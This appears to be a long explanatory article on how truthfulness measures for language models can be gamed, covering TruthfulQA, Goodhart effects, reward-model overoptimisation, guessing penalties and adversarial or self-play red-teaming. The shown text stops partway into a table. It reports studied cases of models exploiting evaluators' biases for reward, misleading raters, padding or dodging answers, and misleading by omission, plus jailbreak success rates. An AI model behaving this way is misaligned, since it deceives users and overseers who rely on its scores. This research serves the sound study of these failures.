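# Adversarially updated evaluators and fixed metrics for truthful AI

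## What a truthfulness measure is and how training can spoil it

A truthfulness measure is a procedure for scoring the apparent truth of answers from language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Some measures are lists of questions with an answer key. Others split an answer into separate claims and look each one up, or use a second model as the judge. Researchers use these measures to compare models, and developers also use them to train models by rewarding answers that score well.

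A score that tracks truth reasonably well when it is only used to compare models may stop doing so once a model is trained on it. Every measure accepts some falsehoods, and over thousands of rounds of practice at scoring highly, the model learns to produce whatever the measure accepts. One proposed remedy is to update the measure as the model improves, by writing new questions, retraining the scoring model on the latest answers, or training an opponent to look for faults. However, these updates can also make the measure track truth less well.

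### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A model that mistakenly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but not truthful. To be truthful, an honest system must also be "undeluded", meaning that it believes only true things.

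Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the target. Checking honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and it is unclear what would count as a belief in a language model. Rewarding honesty can also lead to what they call strategic delusion. If a system is rewarded for a certain falsehood and must also pass an honesty check, training can meet both conditions by making the system believe the falsehood.

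In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) defined a lie as a statement that the model itself believes to be false. To tell lies from mistakes, they looked for signs that the model had the right answer available. In one of their tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording is neutral and wrongly when the prompt implies that the user means harm. An answer key alone would show that the model's answers were wrong, but not whether it had the right ones available.

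A system that never states anything satisfies both definitions perfectly, so a measure has to count refusals too. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with each of five published methods for improving factual accuracy. With one of them, FLAME, accuracy on the short factual questions the model attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model declined 85% of the questions, up from 81%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

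### How a score takes the place of truth

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of human text, which teaches it common misconceptions along with facts. Developers then train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly answers prompts and receives a number, the reward, for each answer. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make high-reward answers more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, and whatever supplies the reward is the *evaluator*. A common alternative, preference optimisation, uses the evaluator to sort answers into better and worse, then trains the policy on the pairs. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point.

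The evaluator may be a *reward model*, trained on preferences or labels to predict how good an answer is, or a *verifier*, trained to predict whether a solution is correct. It may also be a *judge* that gives a verdict, perhaps with help from a *critic* that reports faults.

These measures are all substitutes for truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain of substitutes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's ratings. Ratings from people in a hurry stand in for correctness as careful experts with no time limit would establish it. A reward model then imitates those ratings, and it is usually the only one of the three that is practical to run on every training answer. The paper's experiments suggested that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses and that training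 on its scores produces answers that exploit them. On one reading-comprehension task, training left correctness almost unchanged while the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

That result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training code, corrected one experiment and saw no support for the original claim. They describe their counter-evidence as partial, so the size of the effect on human evaluators remains open. It is easier to show that approval can diverge from truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model answered a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" with "That's incredibly powerful."

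Automated fact-checking removes the hurried rater and brings in other gaps. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a policy against VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. Rewarding the share of supported claims taught the model to write less, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty. Rewarding detail as well left room for another dodge. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and followed this with a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three parts, where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims:

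reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. The original paper reported 23.1 points higher precision and 23% more supported facts across six benchmarks. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the same method for a tenth of the published training steps and found no comparable gain, and 36% of their model's biographies still contained claims that were true but irrelevant. A run this short cannot refute the original result, but it suggests that the relevance term only partly closes the loophole.

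### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this to the design of AI systems. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms, with examples from wind speeds and school tests, and each has a counterpart in truthful answers.

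*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a score equals the truth plus random error, selecting the highest score also selects for errors that raise it. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A developer who samples a hundred answers and trains on the top scorer is therefore selecting partly for chance differences in extraction. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

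In the *extremal* case, optimisation pushes answers into a range where the measure no longer tracks truthfulness. Among biographies of normal length, a high share of supported claims is a fair sign of a reliable writer. But FAITH, another of the five retrained methods, got the highest precision of the group, 37.4%, with biographies that averaged 0.6 claims each. The untrained model's precision was 35.1%, and its biographies averaged twelve supported facts.

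*Causal* Goodhart arises when a score correlates with the goal for some reason, and training raises the score in a way that bypasses that reason. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may come to favour length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. Exact dates could cause the same problem. People who have looked something up tend to give exact dates, but a policy rewarded for them can supply them without having better information.

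In the fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent exploits the measure to serve its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Training resembles the bounty because the reward gives the policy something to gain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. With long enough training, it learned to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for incorrect solutions, apparently by exploiting the evaluator's bias towards agreement. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. This does not require an intention to deceive. As Evans and colleagues point out, a system only has to vary its statements and generalise about which kind scores well.

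How much harm follows depends on the shape of the evaluator's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the law is weak: further optimisation brings little. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the law can be strong, and among the top-scoring answers a higher score then goes with a *worse* result. An evaluator with a few spectacular blind spots may thus be a more dangerous training target than one that is slightly wrong all the time. (Overoptimisation, meaning training past the point where true quality starts to fall, has measured curves of its own, which belong with reward models.)

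### The gap between score and truth

Detecting any of this takes a *held-out audit*, a correctness check that serves only to measure the result and never as a reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the known final answers to school mathematics problems, which the judge never saw. The *judge–truth gap* is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. It splits exactly into two kinds of error:

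gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true, and a judge accepts 90% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones. It passes 54 true answers and 8 false ones, or 62 in all. The gap between the share it passes and the share that are true is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two points. The judge misjudged 14 answers, but the gap is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If training then makes the false answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 80% of them, it passes 86 answers, although still only 60 are true. The last row below shows how the original judge scores a policy that really improved.

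| | True answers | True, accepted | False, accepted | All accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 54 | 8 | 62 | +2 |
| Training makes false answers persuasive | 60 | 54 | 32 | 86 | +26 |
| Training makes more answers true | 90 | 81 | 2 | 83 | −7 |

Anyone who sees only the "all accepted" column would prefer the policy that learned to fool the judge.

The judge itself need not change for this to happen. Zhou froze a judge and found that it accepted 65% of one policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. A false-positive rate describes a judge together with the answers in front of it, and training changes the answers. (The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, a limit that becomes important when models judge themselves.)

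Escaping Goodhart effects means that accuracy on the held-out audit rises along with the score. A gap between the two can remain, and the regressional effect makes one practically unavoidable.

### What can change

"Updating the measure" can refer to four changes. Developers can write new *questions*, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorising answers but doesn't remove a judge's blind spots. They can retrain the *evaluator's weights* on the policy's latest answers; an evaluator retrained this way is *updated*, and one that is not is *fixed*, or frozen. They can train an *opponent*, such as a critic or a rival debater, without changing the judge that evaluates its arguments. They can also change the *source of correctness labels*, which may be an answer key, human raters, or another model's outputs. Training the policy and the evaluator or opponent in one loop is called *co-training*.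 *Self-play* is co-training in which a model trains against copies of itself or against itself in another role.

Collecting fresh training data is different from updating the evaluator. FactAlign, also among the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, periodically collects new answers from the current policy but scores them with the same fact-checking procedure each time.

The source of labels limits what the other updates can achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains why with a thought experiment in which a very capable model is given a long list of answers that a person has marked right or wrong. The model could learn the rule "tell the truth" or the rule "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true". Both rules fit the list if every mark is correct, but only the second fits perfectly if even one mark is mistaken. More labels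 from the same person do not help, because they reflect the same beliefs.

An *external check*, a source of correctness that neither the policy nor the learned evaluator can alter, distinguishes the rules wherever the person is mistaken. A few such checks may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator true answers for 10% of prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse in accuracy.

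### The case for holding still and the case for moving

A fixed metric makes scores comparable during training. If the measure changes, a higher score may come from a better policy or from an easier measure. Amatya and colleagues found that switching the grading model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also found that checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the methods' ranking. A fixed metric also lets outsiders rerun the test and inspect its mistakes. But those mistakes stay the same throughout training, so the policy has more time to learn to exploit them.

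Evans and colleagues argue, by contrast, that standards should rise as AI improves, because they expect it to get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed norm. They propose to judge a falsehood partly by whether other current systems would have recognised it, so the standard tightens as those systems get better. They also want evaluators to understand a topic at least as well as the system being evaluated. A frozen judge cannot meet that requirement for long if the system keeps improving.

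An updated evaluator needs labels that the policy has not influenced. If its new labels come from raters whom the policy has learned to please, or from a model with the policy's blind spots, retraining will make the evaluator agree with the policy more and with the facts less, though its scores may still look good. Developers can guard against this by keeping the audit fixed while they update the evaluator, so that audit results stay comparable over time. This works for arithmetic and for facts about well-documented lives, but not for claims that nobody can yet check, because no audit of them is possible.

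## TruthfulQA and question sets renewed by red-teaming

The simplest fixed evaluator is a list of questions with an answer key. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known one for truthfulness. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, from health and law to conspiracies and fiction, and each invites a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

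Lin and colleagues call such an answer an *imitative falsehood*, because the model's training text makes it likely. GPT-3 also got multiplications wrong, but because it had not learned the patterns in its training text well enough. A bigger model should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat more superstitions, since it imitates people better.

### Building and grading the questions

Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely. They tested each one several times on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They used this experience to write another 380, which they included without testing them on the model. Every question comes with true and false reference answers and a source, often a Wikipedia page.

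In TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Lin and colleagues graded the answers themselves and scored informativeness separately. They also had two outsiders test the questions. One answered 250 of them with internet access, and 94% of the answers counted as true. The other picked the true answer from a pair and disagreed with the answer key on 7% of 100 questions. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' own mistakes. Even so, when a model scores in the mid-nineties, the key itself is open to dispute, and further training on it could teach the model the key's errors.

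Because human grading is slow, TruthfulQA also introduced GPT-judge, a smaller GPT-3 trained on about 22,000 labelled examples to label answers as true or false. TruthfulQA reports that GPT-judge agreed with human graders on 90–96% of answers from models outside its training data, but on only 80% when a prompt led GPT-3 to write long-form answers. On the human participant's answers, it agreed with the graders 89.5% of the time, whereas a judge that called every answer true would have agreed 94% of the time. GPT-judge tended to reject long or qualified answers, including a correct explanation of why astronauts float in the International Space Station. It had been trained on early models' answers, which were short and mostly false, and it was less reliable on answers from a better-informed person.

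Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-judge on answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions and did not intend it for other questions. Anyone who adds questions therefore has to collect new labels too.

### Why larger models did worse

In most families of models that Lin and colleagues tested, the larger versions were less truthful. These are the results for GPT-3, where the truth score is the average of the graders' ratings between 0 and 1:

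| Parameters | True answers | True and informative | Truth score, unfiltered questions | Truth score, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 0.28 | 0.14 |

(The last column follows by arithmetic from the published scores for the whole set and for the unfiltered questions.)

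The share of true answers fell by almost half as the model grew, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly. Much of the small models' advantage came from responses that didn't answer the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror."

Filtering questions against one model distorts its comparison with others. The largest GPT-3 did slightly better than the next largest on the unfiltered questions, but much worse on the filtered ones. Dropping the questions a model gets right leaves a set rich in that model's mistakes, including some it made by chance. Other models make different mistakes, so they look better by comparison. The filter therefore partly explains why the largest GPT-3 came last, but it doesn't explain the broader trend, since the two smallest versions also beat the largest on the unfiltered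 questions.

Other evidence also suggests that imitation causes many of the errors. GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to filter the questions, gave 43.6% true answers at the smallest size and 26.8% at the largest. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, which suggests that odd wording was not the cause. However, GPT-Neo/J was trained on text similar to GPT-3's, so the two may share faults unrelated to popular misconceptions.

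### TruthfulQA as a target

Lin and colleagues raised the largest GPT-3's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1% just by adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the gain came from noncommittal answers, and a policy rewarded for truthfulness alone could learn to give them too.

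Scores also rose for better reasons. Soon after the first release, other developers submitted results for models trained on human preferences, equipped with a web browser, or trained to behave as if a prompt had asked for honest answers. These models beat GPT-3, and among the largest of them, scores began to rise with size again. When Anthropic left out the training on the honesty prompt, its model returned to the earlier pattern, in which size did not help. TruthfulQA had thus detected a fault in models trained only to imitate text, and developers now train every major chatbot well beyond that stage. A high score is weak evidence that a model avoids other kinds of falsehood. Lin and colleagues warned that one would not show that a model is truthful in specialised fields.

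Another problem is contamination. The questions and reference answers have been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2021, so training data collected from the web since then may include them. A contaminated model can reproduce the reference answers while still repeating the same misconceptions in other conversations.

The multiple-choice version, in which a model chooses among the reference answers, seems open to a shortcut as well. The paper prints true reference answers for eight sample questions, and five of them are denials, such as that nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles, that no rules govern all AI systems, and that vampires are not real. A policy could learn to pick the denial without learning the facts. Fresh questions remove contamination for a while, but they leave this shortcut in place unless their writers also vary the form of the true answers.

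### Scoring that rewards guessing

TruthfulQA scores the answer "I don't know" as fully truthful. Most other tests give it no credit, which encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating invented facts.

Part of the problem starts earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has faithfully learned the statistics of that text should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but scoring by accuracy discourages this.

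If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true whatever the question, so new questions scored by the same rule still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth could give some.

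They propose to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of L points, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × L

With a penalty of L = t / (1 − t), guessing is worthwhile only if the model's confidence p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. At 60% confidence, guessing scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer.

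The choice of rule can change which model looks best. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Per hundred questions, they would score as follows:

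| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The older model is more accurate by two percentage points but makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting 0.05 points per error is enough to put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point per error, both models score below zero, though neither was told that errors would lose points.

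Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under plain accuracy, the precaution lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, in Gemini's case from 0.46 to 0.55. Stating the penalty also helped without the precaution. With wrong answers penalized either way, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still guessed so often that abstaining every time would have scored higher.

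This experiment shows which behaviour a test would favour, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model on stated penalties. It therefore remains open whether such training would reduce invention in ordinary conversation, where, as they acknowledge, users rarely state a penalty. Heavy penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, an answer that does not exactly match the key may be valid but missing from it. At a penalty of 9, each such mistake lowers the model's score by ten points.

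### Adversarial NLI: new questions in rounds

A question set can also change whenever the models improve. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Adversarial NLI* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. The task is narrower than truthfulness because the passage contains most of the evidence, but it resembles checking a claim against a source.

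The method is a form of red-teaming, or deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. A paid writer saw a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the current model would get wrong. One passage told of a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model failed to recognize that this follows from the passage. Whenever a writer fooled the model, at least two other people checked the label. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the new examples and started the next round.

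| Round | Model under attack | Apparent errors | Errors confirmed by checkers | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several versions of RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The model became harder to fool after the first round. The rate of confirmed errors rose slightly in round 3, probably because the passages were more varied and included news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%. The improvement came partly from new training data and partly from the switch from BERT to RoBERTa, which was already a stronger model. The number of tries is not quite comparable across rounds, because Nie and colleagues raised the limit from five to ten after round 1.

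BERT's scores on rounds 2 and 3 give a better idea of how much training on one round helped with later ones, since the writers in those rounds were no longer trying to fool it. Training on the first round's examples raised its accuracy only from 28.9% to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3, still below the 33% expected from random guessing.

Filtering biases the results here too, as it does in TruthfulQA. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on round 1, compared with 67.6% for XLNet. XLNet scored higher on rounds 2 and 3, where the writers wrote examples to fool RoBERTa.

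In the last two rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors, so without them the test would have contained many doubtful labels. Nie and colleagues also compared training on confirmed examples with training on unchecked ones. In the later rounds, the model trained on unchecked examples performed no better than chance.

It is less clear whether such data helps on ordinary examples. In one comparison, Nie and colleagues replaced half of an ordinary training set with adversarial examples and kept its size the same. Accuracy on round 1 rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. On two standard tests, it fell from 92.5% to 92.3% (SNLI) and rose from 89.8% to 90.3% (MNLI). These last two changes are small and in opposite directions, so they show only that the adversarial data did no harm, although Nie and colleagues describe it as more efficient even for the standard tests. Some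 of the same researchers later opened Dynabench, a public website where people tried to fool current models on this and other language tasks.

### An attacker that trains alongside the defender

Human writers are slow, taking three to six minutes on average for each confirmed example in Adversarial NLI. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a model that plays both attacker and defender. The paper addresses harmful output, such as help with a crime, rather than falsehood.

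In each round the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a request to make it harder to handle. Half of the requests are harmful and half are innocent. The model then answers as the defender, without access to the attacker's private reasoning. A separate classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for a harmful answer, and also for refusing an innocent request or failing to refuse a harmful one. The attacker gains the points the defender loses. Without the innocent requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

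The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. At such an equilibrium, no prompt leads to an unsafe answer. If one did, the attacker could send it every time and win every round, but the defender could prevent this by refusing everything, since a refusal is never unsafe. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "unsafe" means whatever the classifier classifies as unsafe.

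Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only one side. An attacker trained against a frozen defender kept succeeding and stopped exploring, and 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon handled those almost perfectly but did worse on new ones. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the results on test requests were as follows:

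| | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded (WildJailbreak) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts that succeeded (DAN) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Innocent but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play had a large advantage on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests that the attacker rewrote in training, but none on DAN. Self-play also came with slightly more needless refusals. Multi-turn attacks, which the training had not covered, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

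The classifier stayed frozen throughout, so the defender might have learned to exploit its errors. Liu and colleagues checked this with other classifiers and with tests that have their own labels, and most of the gains remained. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA only as one of several checks that the training had not damaged the model's general abilities.

### From harmful answers to false ones

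The same loop could in principle target falsehoods. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, defines a *negligent falsehood* as a false statement that was unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. One proposal is to search for tasks that lead a model to make such statements, train it to do better on them, and repeat until even a determined search finds very few. Targeting only negligent falsehoods keeps the effort on carelessness rather than missing knowledge, since a model that lacks a fact needs to learn more or to say that it doesn't know.

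Part of the equilibrium argument applies here too, because a defender can always say "I don't know", just as it can always refuse. At an equilibrium, it would therefore make no statement that the judge considers false. But while a classifier can often recognise dangerous instructions by reading them, it can't recognise a false date that way. If the judge is wrong about something, the attacker earns points by asking about it, so self-play would train the attacker to find the judge's errors and the defender to repeat them.

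An external check avoids this problem where one exists. FactScore, for example, splits a biography into claims and looks each one up in Wikipedia. In Adversarial NLI, the passage and the human checkers provided the external check.

### Deception outside the standard

Critics object that even if such training worked perfectly, a model could mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a customer asks an AI sales assistant whether a used car is reliable. The assistant replies that the previous owner drove it to work every day for six years, but doesn't mention that the gearbox failed last month. If training also rewards sales, a ban on false statements pushes the model towards answers like this. Blocking most ways of misleading people may achieve little if the remaining ones work just as well. Customers could even end up worse off, because an assistant with a reputation for never lying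 makes them less careful.

One reply is to ask the system about its own answers, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. The customer could ask whether an independent mechanic would say that the answer left out something important. The assistant must then either admit the omission or state an outright falsehood, which the standard covers. This only helps customers who think to ask, and a system that has detailed information about its users could identify those who never do. But professional testers can ask such questions systematically before release, and if the penalties are heavy enough, they need to catch only a fraction of the cases. They still need a judge that can tell whether an answer was misleading, and labels for that are harder to get than labels for dates.

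The seriousness of the objection depends on what else the training rewards. Superstitions copied from the web and guesses encouraged by accuracy scoring are not attempts to mislead anyone, so removing them does not push a model toward other ways of misleading people. Removing errors can have that effect when the model is also rewarded for sales or approval. Even a reward for factual accuracy can shift a problem elsewhere, as it did with the padded answer about Leon Wildes. Red-teamers can add true but misleading answers to their list of failures if people agree often enough on which answers are misleading.

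## Reward models trained once or retrained on the latest answers

Writing new questions usually leaves the grader unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the grader is often a reward model, and the policy may train against it for thousands of steps. Developers can train the reward model once and freeze it, or keep retraining it on the policy's latest answers. Retraining did better in most experiments that compared the two, but nearly all of those experiments had a reliable source of new labels.

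### Measuring overoptimisation

To find the point at which a rising score stops meaning better answers, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treating its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score represents human preference, not truthfulness.

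They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. In reinforcement learning, they do. Either way the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's own score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

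best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and β how quickly that return shrinks. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
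| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises the divergence to 10 and lowers the gain to 1.16. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 0.74 when d = e², or about 7.4, and falls to zero at d = e³, or about 20.

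Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, were less prone to overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve quality at a given distance, although this result may depend on the training settings.

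Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the score is the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, expected quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score suggests. For example, if the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the truth, expected quality rises by three quarters of a point for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues therefore link regressional Goodhart to α and attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's answers fall outside the range that the reward model was trained on.

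### Why fresh labels could help

If a reward model favours length because longer answers in its training data were better, the policy will learn to write answers longer than any in that data. Labels on these new answers would show that the extra length no longer helps. Retraining on these labels brings the policy's current answers back within the range of the reward model's training data.

The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose developers split a distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

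R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds β · d · log k to the gain. In the example above, covering the distance of 7.4 in four rounds instead of one raises the gain from 0.74 to about 1.76. Retraining does not change the α term, so it does not reduce the regressional effect. Taken literally, the formula implies that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short, and they did not test its assumptions.

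Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but gives an agent a proxy that includes only some of them. The agent can keep raising its score by taking resources from the attributes left out, and under certain conditions the person's loss has no limit.

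This produces the same rise and fall in a small example where 12 units of effort are divided among an answer's accuracy, clarity and caveats. The answer's value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, but the proxy counts only accuracy and clarity.

| Accuracy | Clarity | Caveats | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
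| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

As the caveats approach zero, the true value falls without limit. But a person who looks at the third row can see that caveats have become scarce and switch to a proxy that counts them. If the new proxy leaves out clarity, clarity will start to suffer and the person will have to step in again. Updating can therefore succeed even when each proxy would fail if optimised indefinitely, but only if the person notices which attribute is suffering and acts before the damage is permanent. With truthfulness, the first condition is the doubtful one, because a convincing falsehood doesn't look as if it lacks any attribute.

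### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining over four rounds, again with a gold reward model in place of people. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, picked the better answer in each pair. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in a second set of runs) on these choices, then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated almost every arrangement with eight random seeds, and one with four, and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

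They compared the options for three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
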